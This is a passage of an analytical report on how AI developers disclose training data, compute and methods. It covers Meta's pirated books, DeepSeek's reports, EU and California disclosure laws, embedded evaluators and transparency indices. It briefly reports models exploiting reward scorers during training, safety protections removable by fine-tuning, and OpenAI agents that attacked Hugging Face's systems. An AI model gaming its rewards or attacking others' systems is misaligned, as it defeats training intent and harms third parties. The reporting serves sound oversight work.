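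In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the books was fair use, because the thirteen authors then in the case hadn't produced useful evidence that the models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that his decision covered only those authors and didn't make Meta's training lawful in general. According to the ruling, Meta had discussed licences with publishers, but gave up and decided to use Library Genesis instead. In 2024 it downloaded more books through another pirate site, Anna's Archive, and it didn't deny the downloads.

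The authors also claimed that Meta had deleted copyright notices from the books to hide what it was doing, and that it had passed pirated copies on to others while downloading them. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that normally uploads files to other users as it downloads them. Chhabria dismissed the first claim two days after the fair-use ruling, reasoning that Meta couldn't have been concealing an infringement if the copying was fair use. He left the second claim for later.

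The messages and the ruling show that Meta used pirated books and that someone responsible for Llama planned to keep this quiet. They don't show who decided what went into the Llama 3.1 report, or why Meta stopped naming even harmless sources such as Wikipedia. Meta may have expected a list without the books to attract attention, which would explain why it left out the whole table instead of one row, but this is only a guess.

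### DeepSeek-V3's published bill

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains nearly all the numbers another laboratory would want. It gives the number of layers (61), the width (7,168) and the number of experts, and explains how the model routes each token to them. It also gives the optimiser settings, including every change in learning rate over the 14.8 trillion training tokens.

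DeepSeek even published a bill for the training:

| Stage | Hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Readers can check the first row. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for this hardware. DeepSeek warned that the total leaves out its earlier research and trial runs. Many people missed this and treated $5.6 million as the full cost of developing the model, but anyone who read the report could correct them.

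The V3 report describes the data in only a few sentences. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematics and code, added languages other than English and Chinese, and removed more duplicated material. It didn't name any sources or say what share of the data each kind made up. Earlier in 2024, in a paper on a model that could also interpret images, DeepSeek said it had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive. It may have used the same books for V3, but the V3 report doesn't say.

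### What rivals learned from R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's training tasks, rewards and learning algorithm, none of which OpenAI had described for o1.

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which it gave the pretrained V3 problems in mathematics, programming and logic without any worked solutions. A program awarded equal points for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during long training, and because retraining the scorer would take more compute.

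The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts with each other. For each problem the model writes 16 answers. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for that answer and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 rewards. Suppose that four answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model solves the problem every time or never, all the rewards are equal, and it learns nothing from that problem. PPO, the usual algorithm at the time, needs a second network to predict rewards, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO saves the memory and computing for that network.

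During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also became much longer, although the rewards did not favour length. DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens at first, then doubled the limit after 8,200 steps, and both the score and the length jumped. A competitor could learn from this that setting the limit too low keeps the model's score down.

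DeepSeek also openly reported that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, it therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the right language, even though that reward slightly reduced performance. In a later stage, it also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless, as judged by other models. It used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit them.

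With this information, a laboratory that already had a strong pretrained model could try the method without first working out which rewards and algorithm to use. It would also know that it could start without a large collection of human-written reasoning. OpenAI may have trained o1 with a different method, but R1 showed one way to reach similar scores. DeepSeek also let anyone read R1's chain of thought and train other models on it, as NVIDIA did for Llama-Nemotron.

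### What peer review added

The first version of the R1 paper still left out some details, such as the learning rate and the cost of the reinforcement learning. Within days the company Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing data and code.

*Nature* published an expanded, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* in September 2025. It gives the learning rate, sampling settings and batch size. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or 1.6 passes through the problem set, which implies about 208,000 different problems and 5.3 million attempts. For R1's later training, DeepSeek reported 66,000 pairs of answers for judging helpfulness and 106,000 examples for judging safety. In an added safety assessment, DeepSeek rated R1 as moderately safe, on a par with GPT-4o, and warned that people could remove a public model's protections by training it further.

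DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, including the R1-Zero experiment. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 1.6 × 10^23 operations at the speed Epoch AI usually assumes. Before DeepSeek published the cost, Epoch AI had estimated 6 × 10^23 operations, nearly four times as many, and nobody outside OpenAI can make a similar correction for o1.

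The revised paper also adds a paragraph on V3's pretraining data. DeepSeek wrote that it had used only web pages and e-books, with no deliberately created synthetic text. But it acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. This admission was awkward because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on its output. Readers can't check whether DeepSeek added such text on purpose, and they still don't know which e-books it used.

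### The V4 report

DeepSeek continued to publish its methods in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, uses 13 billion per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek again listed the layers, widths, batch sizes and step sizes.

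DeepSeek also explained how it dealt with jumps in the loss during training, which can ruin an expensive run. Going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the experts and found two remedies that could save weeks for a competitor training a model of this size. One was to cap certain values, and the other was to choose each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. DeepSeek admitted that it didn't fully understand why the remedies worked and said it was publishing them so that others could investigate.

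The V4 report has less information about hardware than V3's. V3's introduction included a table of chip-hours and cost, but V4's doesn't, and V4's section on pretraining doesn't identify the chips. DeepSeek did report testing one technique on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so DeepSeek may have had political reasons to be less specific.

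The data section is again short. DeepSeek listed web pages, mathematics, code and long documents, especially scientific papers, and said it had filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated text. It mostly followed its V3 cleaning procedure, which it had hardly described.

### Competition and copyright

Legal risk is the most likely reason Meta withheld its data sources in 2024. A list of sources is most useful to copyright owners, and the email about not disclosing Library Genesis also supports this explanation. If Meta had mainly wanted to hold back competitors, it probably would not have published the filtering steps for Llama 3.1. Large laboratories already know the main sources, but they are much less likely to know which duplicate lines to delete or what share of mathematics works best, which Meta had used a lot of compute to find out.

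The case against DeepSeek is weaker because no comparable internal documents are public, and a Chinese company may worry less about American copyright suits. DeepSeek may also see its data as its only remaining advantage after releasing the model and the method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes most of Meta's gains to better data and larger scale, so the data clearly has commercial value. Protecting that value would explain why DeepSeek doesn't describe its filtering and data mixture, but not why it doesn't name any book collections.

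Competition is a better explanation for why other companies hide their methods. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it didn't make its money by selling access to models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. DeepSeek does sell access, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that year that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* also puts the model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. A developer that is behind can attract users and researchers by publishing, and the companies ahead of it have less to learn from its report. OpenAI would have more to lose by publishing the details of o1 than DeepSeek had with R1.

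DeepSeek's openness also limits how much safety OpenAI could gain by withholding o1's training method. Even if people could have misused that method, DeepSeek had within five months published one that worked about as well, along with a model that anyone could download.

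## What law requires and what outside reviewers may see

Every omission described so far was the developer's own decision. In August 2025 the European Union began to require developers of general-purpose AI models to disclose some facts about training, and California followed in January 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. As a result, the public has learned a few of the missing facts, but most of what developers must now disclose goes to people who have to keep it confidential.

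### Who receives which facts in the EU

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must write a public summary of its training content. It must also prepare technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request, and a shorter document for companies that build products on the model. Only the summary has to be published, according to the Commission's explanation quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The table compares the ten facts with the summary template and the Act's two annexes on documentation.

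| Fact | Public summary | Authorities, on request | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token count | One of three ranges | Number of data points | No |
| Named data sources | Large public datasets, crawlers, main websites | Type and origin of data | Type and origin of data |
| Data mixture | No shares | Scope and main characteristics | No shares |
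| Filtering | Illegal content and copyright opt-outs only | Cleaning and filtering methods | Methods of selecting and cleaning data |
| Optimiser settings | No | Training methods and key design choices | No |
| Training compute | No | Yes | No |
| Hardware and duration | No | Duration | No |
| Post-training method and data | Kinds of data | Methods and data | Kinds of data |

The authorities can therefore obtain most of the kinds of information OpenAI published about GPT-3, but they have to protect any trade secrets in it. Business customers are entitled to the parameter count. The Act also lets developers protect trade secrets from these customers, so it isn't clear how much they learn in practice.

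Compute also determines how strict the rules are. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The developer must notify the Commission when a model passes this threshold, but doesn't have to publish the figure. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source developers may skip some of the documentation unless their model is classed as a systemic risk. They must publish the training summary either way.

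### The template for the public summary

The European Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". The template is a six-page form with sections on the model, the data sources and the processing of the data. For text, developers choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla would all fall in the middle range, although Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as many tokens as GPT-3. The campaign group Open Future had proposed that developers report exact figures for the size and composition of the data, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that the AI Office had settled for approximate ranges.

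The most demanding field covers the websites a developer has crawled. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* described the requirement as a list of the top 10 per cent of these sites, and reported confusion over its scope. Developers can disclose much less about licensed data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Before the Commission wrote the template, the technology industry argued against detailed disclosure. Warso and Gahntz (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Can Increase Transparency Around AI Training Data*, quote a trade association's demand that trade secrets be "safeguarded at all costs". They replied that EU law requires a balance between trade secrets and the public interest, and that summarizing the data is different from releasing it. They also wanted developers to describe their filtering, because it can change what a dataset contains.

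Rivals can't easily work out how a developer filters text for quality or how much of each kind it uses, so the industry's argument for secrecy is stronger for these details than for the names of websites. The template already protects these more valuable secrets, because it doesn't require developers to disclose them.

### Five summaries, none from the leading developers

The duty to publish applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only the usual brief descriptions of training data in the two companies' documents, far short of what the template requires.

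Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for summaries more systematically in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a study announced in March 2026. In January 2026, they searched the websites, model repositories and technical reports of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and found none. A wider search found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

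Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 checks. A sufficient answer earned one point, a partial answer half a point, and a missing or evasive answer nothing, and important questions carried more weight. They used these points to calculate a score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). Apertus, a Swiss model, did best, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33 and 25. Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

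One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, so small differences between scores mean little. A high score doesn't always mean the developer disclosed a lot. Bria AI earned 87 and 95 per cent for an image model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) answered in a second article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that small teams had managed to write summaries, so well-funded laboratories could too. The comparison is a little unfair, because a team that trains on public datasets can list them with less fear of a copyright lawsuit. But that fear doesn't explain why the large companies hadn't filled in even the harmless fields.

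### What the five companies had published by December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By early December, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had each published at least one summary, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list that grew out of the study.

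The prospect of fines seems to have had more effect than the duty to publish. Developers must publish the summary by the day they put a model on the EU market. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the market in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026, a month before enforcement began. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) followed six days later, before the model went on the EU market.

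| Model | Public datasets named | Websites crawled | User data | Grades for transparency and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl | Categories only | ChatGPT and Codex | C+ and D+ |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Four sectors, such as "legal" | Products such as the Gemini app | C+ and C |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl | Categories, and endings such as .com | Chats and coding sessions, with permission | C and D+ |
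| xAI's Grok 4.5 | None | Categories only | Grok | C and C |

Meta's summary for Muse Spark got a C and a D+. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) dates the model's release to 8 April and the summary's last update to 8 July. All five companies ticked the highest range for text, so the form's only measure of the amount of text doesn't distinguish between them.

The summaries contain some new facts that a publisher could not find in the models' system cards or model cards. Anthropic disclosed that part of the data for Opus 5 "comes from acquired physical texts", which fits the book-scanning project the public had learned about from a court. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal models. Google names the Gemini app as one source of user data. OpenAI says it uses the American government's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude.

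Other answers could describe almost any large model. OpenAI and xAI describe their models' languages in the same sentence, which begins "Multilingual, with strong English coverage". Their lists of website categories are also nearly identical, and both include "region-specific portals". One company may have copied the other, or both may have used the same lawyers' draft. Either way, a reader can't tell the two datasets apart from these answers.

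In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Those that named Common Crawl didn't state which edition they used. Common Crawl regularly publishes new editions, so website owners can't check whether their pages were included unless they know which one was used. The Lab also had to search extensively to find the summaries. OpenAI, for instance, linked to them from a general help page on the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

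A low grade from the Lab doesn't show that a summary breaks the law, because the Lab counts optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who disclose more. Its count of missing summaries is preliminary. By December it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought still needed one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. One of Google's 14 is a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google covers in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google considers one summary enough for the whole family, but the Lab objects that the models differ too much.

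On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks. Another set concerned safety and security. In October Arab48 also reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but it said the replies were about safety. The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law.

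The Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer in early August. By December its list also included ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's summary for V4 received a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, although DeepSeek had published far more about the model's architecture and training than any of the five American companies had about their flagship models.

### California's AB 2013

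California's law, AB 2013, is about training data only. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022, and developers had to publish their descriptions by 1 January 2026. They have to give a high-level summary of their datasets, covering points such as:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- whether the data includes copyrighted work or personal information
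- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- how the developer cleaned it
- when the developer collected it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Developers don't have to disclose a model's size, architecture or training compute. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted broad descriptions and avoided details about particular datasets. The data paragraphs in the companies' system cards are similarly broad, but the law at least requires developers to address subjects that they can skip in a card. OpenAI's card for Astra has a 23-word sentence on training data, which covers only one of the points above, data cleaning.

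xAI sued California to block the law. It made two main arguments, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, outlines. One is that the law forces the company to reveal trade secrets and so violates the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The other is that it compels xAI to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. xAI also told the trial court that consumers don't care about training data.

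The trial court refused to stop California from enforcing the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whitmer and Rashkovich announced in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (July 2026) that they had filed a brief supporting the law and that 18 other organisations had signed it. The appeals court hadn't ruled by then.

Whitmer and Rashkovich compare the required description to a food ingredient list. They argue that courts have long allowed governments to make companies publish basic facts about their products, and that AB 2013 doesn't require companies to disclose source code or model parameters. They warn that if xAI won on First Amendment grounds, companies could use the same argument against other AI disclosure laws, including New York's RAISE Act.

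xAI's property argument has some legal basis. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It also held that a company can't expect secrecy for information it submits when it already knows the government may publish it. xAI's claim is therefore strongest for data it collected before California passed the law in 2024.

xAI must show that a general description would reveal a secret, which is difficult. While appealing, it published its EU summary, which disclosed that it uses licensed data, users' conversations and synthetic data, and that its crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026. California also requires most of this information. xAI could reply that it kept the EU summary vague to protect its secrets, and that California might demand more. Its First Amendment claim doesn't depend on secrecy, because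 xAI objects to being forced to publish the information.

California faces a related problem in deciding how much detail to require. Accepting descriptions as general as those OpenAI and Anthropic posted would threaten few trade secrets but give the public little information. Requiring the names of datasets would make the law more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's case.

### Evaluators inside the companies

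A developer can also show its confidential facts to an outside reviewer, who reports only the conclusions. OpenAI promised something like this in the GPT-4 report, saying it would share further details with third parties. For some purposes, this kind of review is a good substitute for publication. If a developer claims that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, a reviewer who sees the number of parameters and tokens can use the 6ND rule to confirm the claim without revealing either number. A reviewer could also search the training data for test questions and publish the percentage found.

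But a reviewer can't answer questions that nobody has thought to ask, such as whether a developer used a particular novel. A reviewer's approval also doesn't give other laboratories the information they need to repeat a training run. And readers have to trust that the reviewer was competent, saw the right material and was free to report what it showed.

The last condition was in dispute in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having company staff watch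 evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

According to Reuters, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

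OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. If they report major redactions, readers still can't judge whether the missing information would have changed their view of the model. Another source told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to a model's risks. The reward design for a reasoning model is one example.

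Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should work.

An earlier investigation shows how this dependence can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings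 and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that, while drafting and redacting the report, they had considered that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

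## What counts across many reports show

A few well-known documents, such as the GPT-4 report, could misrepresent the industry. OpenAI might be an exception, or critics might notice what a developer leaves out and overlook what it adds. Three studies reduce this risk by checking many documents against a list of questions. One follows OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-4, another compares 13 companies, and the third covers 41 models whose parameters anyone can download.

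### OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-4

*Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) examines nine documents about OpenAI's models and several versions of the company's rules for users. It looks for information on nine subjects, including how OpenAI developed each model, why and how the company released it, its limitations and the harm it might do. For each subject, the paper assesses how complete and clear the information is, and whether OpenAI showed awareness of the consequences for society.

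Xu and Mustafaraj found that OpenAI gave more and more detail about model development from GPT-1, whose paper could simply cite public datasets, up to GPT-3. With GPT-4, almost all of that detail disappeared. OpenAI also became less open about its decisions to release models. It justified the staged release of GPT-2 at length, but Xu and Mustafaraj found no clear account of why it decided to release GPT-4.

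Coverage of most other subjects improved. The GPT-1 paper only lists its authors, while the GPT-4 report has three pages on who did what. Discussion of limitations grew from about a page and a half for GPT-3 to 17 pages for GPT-4, or from 3.6 to 36.2 per cent of the report.

The discussion of risks clearly grew, but by much less than that tenfold increase suggests. Xu and Mustafaraj counted the same 17 pages a second time, as GPT-4's discussion of harm to society. The GPT-3 paper covers that subject in a separate section of five pages, or 11.9 per cent. If both subjects are combined for both models, the share rises from 15.5 to 36.2 per cent, a little more than double. The percentages also imply totals of only 42 and 47 pages, so they probably leave out appendices. The GPT-4 report and its system card have 98 pages in all, and the 17 pages are about 17 per cent of them.

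The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Their judgements were subjective, and they left out OpenAI's blog posts and GPT-3.5. Without GPT-3.5, the study places the drop in disclosure at GPT-4. The drop began more than three months earlier, with the launch of ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already stopped giving the main training figures with GPT-3.5.

### The fall from 58 to 41

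The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the source of the scores for GPT-4 and o3, covers more companies. Its researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses, from training data to how customers use the finished model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. But the method changed each time, as the table shows.

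| Year | Companies | Average score | Who gathered the information | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers | First list |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies | Same list |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | The companies for seven, the researchers for six | New list, with nine questions unchanged |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the second change. Companies could publish new facts in the reports they prepared for the index, and did so for almost 17 questions on average. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote.

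The lower scores in 2025 can't be compared directly with earlier ones either, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and 36 were changed versions of older ones, often stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

The index also covered different companies. Among those new in 2025, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to work out both years' scores for eight companies that stayed in the index. Their average fell six points, from about 53 to 47, on a stricter list, while the average for the whole index fell 17. Most of the index's fall therefore comes from the change of companies.

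The average fell slightly, but some companies' scores changed much more. Under the new questions, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, Meta from 60 to 31 and the French developer Mistral from 55 to 18. (One passage of the paper lists Meta's score as 28, but 31 fits the published average.) Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

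Rankings avoid part of the problem, because all the companies face the same questions in any one year. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. The new list of questions could still have favoured subjects on which the other four were stronger. But the result matches the change in the two companies' own documents, from GPT-4 to o3 at OpenAI and from Llama 2 to Llama 4 at Meta.

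The share of companies that submitted a report, which doesn't depend on the questions, fell between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the researchers contacted 19 companies, and 14 submitted a report. In 2025 they contacted 23, and seven did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

Wan and colleagues also compare some answers to the same question in both years. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute (6 × 10^23 FLOP). It gave neither for its next model, although its total score was 66, compared with 25 in 2023. Meta had said it used 16,000 A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total chip-hours (7.38 million), not the number of chips. The researchers treat this as a step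 back, but chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for estimating compute. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how common such losses were.

### Training data and compute in 2025

The 2025 results are more reliable for comparing subjects than for showing a trend. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on 89 per cent of them. The table gives the share of available points for five developers and the average for all 13.

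| Subject | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | DeepSeek (R1) | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 17% | 31% |
| Size, make-up and availability of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Compute, hardware and energy | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 44% | 26% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
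| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Rules for users | 60% | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 69% |

OpenAI and Anthropic almost perfectly fit the pattern of writing at length about risk and briefly about training. Google fits it less well, and Meta and DeepSeek hardly fit it at all. Meta said more about its compute than about its safeguards, and it got no points for the safeguards.

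Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the size, make-up and availability of their data. Only IBM and Writer stated how much compute their final training run took. Nine companies named the supplier of their computers, which was easy for most of them because they own the machines. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers whose models probably took the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least about it.

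Writing more about tests also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the results. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests, although OpenAI had published such figures for both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Forty-one open models

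The index tracks companies, and the model it scores for each one can change from year to year. Islam and Zaman instead followed families of models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, from one release to the next. They applied the same 24 questions about pretraining, taken from the 2025 index, to every model, old or new. This avoids the index's main weakness as a measure over time, which is that its questions change. Their 41 entries come from 17 families, ten of which have more than one release. The table gives the scores in order of release.

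| Family | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

The last three families come from developers that release their training data and code as well as the parameters, which earns points directly. Across all ten families, the score fell in 11 of the 24 steps from one release to the next, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more falls among 17 changes would still happen about one time in six, so this is only modest evidence of a general decline. Similarly, between the first and last releases, the score fell in six families, rose in two and stayed the same in two.

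A model's total score can match or exceed its predecessor's even when the developer stops disclosing some details. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, both scored 17. For the newer model, the institute gained points for describing its web crawling, the subjects covered by its data and its hardware, but lost points on compute, the supplier of its computers and whether it had built the model from an earlier one. Llama 3.1 scored two points more than Llama 2. Meta gained points for describing its filtering and hardware, but lost those for the languages in its data and its use of customer data. Across all the steps from an older model to a newer one, Islam and Zaman counted 38 losses and 28 gains.

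DeepSeek's score fell the most steadily. With V3 it lost two points for its description of data processing and gained one for hardware. It lost the hardware point with V3.2, and with V4-Flash it lost the point for stating whether the model derives from another. But none of the 24 questions covers the number of parameters, the architecture or the optimiser settings, all of which DeepSeek published for V4. A score of 3 is therefore a poor measure of how much a rival laboratory could learn from the V4 report.

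The scoring is also strict. Meta got no credit for reporting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1, because it hadn't explained how it measured or estimated the amount. Google reported 14 trillion tokens for the largest version of Gemma 3 but lost the point for data size, probably because the question requires separate amounts for text and images, and Gemma 3 handles both. Only two of the 41 entries earned the point for compute, but several others contain a usable compute figure.

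ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, using published index reports as examples. Both authors then checked every decision against the sources. The second author checked existing scores instead of assigning new ones, so the study has no figure for how often two people would independently agree.

The choice of documents could bias the results in either direction. Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026. Developers had had more time to add documents about older models, which would make newer models look worse. On the other hand, the study normally included only models with a technical report. Llama 4 had none, so the Llama scores stop before Llama 4, for which Meta disclosed less about its filtering. The study also excludes GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, because it covers only models that anyone can download.

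### Agreement, and the question of motive

All three studies found that developers don't reliably keep disclosing what they disclosed before. In the two later studies, disclosure was weakest on the make-up of the training data. Of the 41 open entries, 37 gave the amount of data in enough detail to earn the point, but only two did so for the shares of different languages and three for the shares of different subjects. Among the 13 companies, the lowest-scoring area included the data's size and make-up.

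This agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't work from separate lists. Islam and Zaman took all their questions from the 2025 index, and Xu and Mustafaraj condensed seven of their nine subjects mostly from its first edition. A question that is missing from the index, or too strict in it, can affect more than one study.

A count of missing facts can't explain why they are missing. Islam and Zaman warn that a lost point doesn't prove that a developer deliberately withheld information. Xu and Mustafaraj hypothesize that OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a company with investors gave it more reason to protect its methods.

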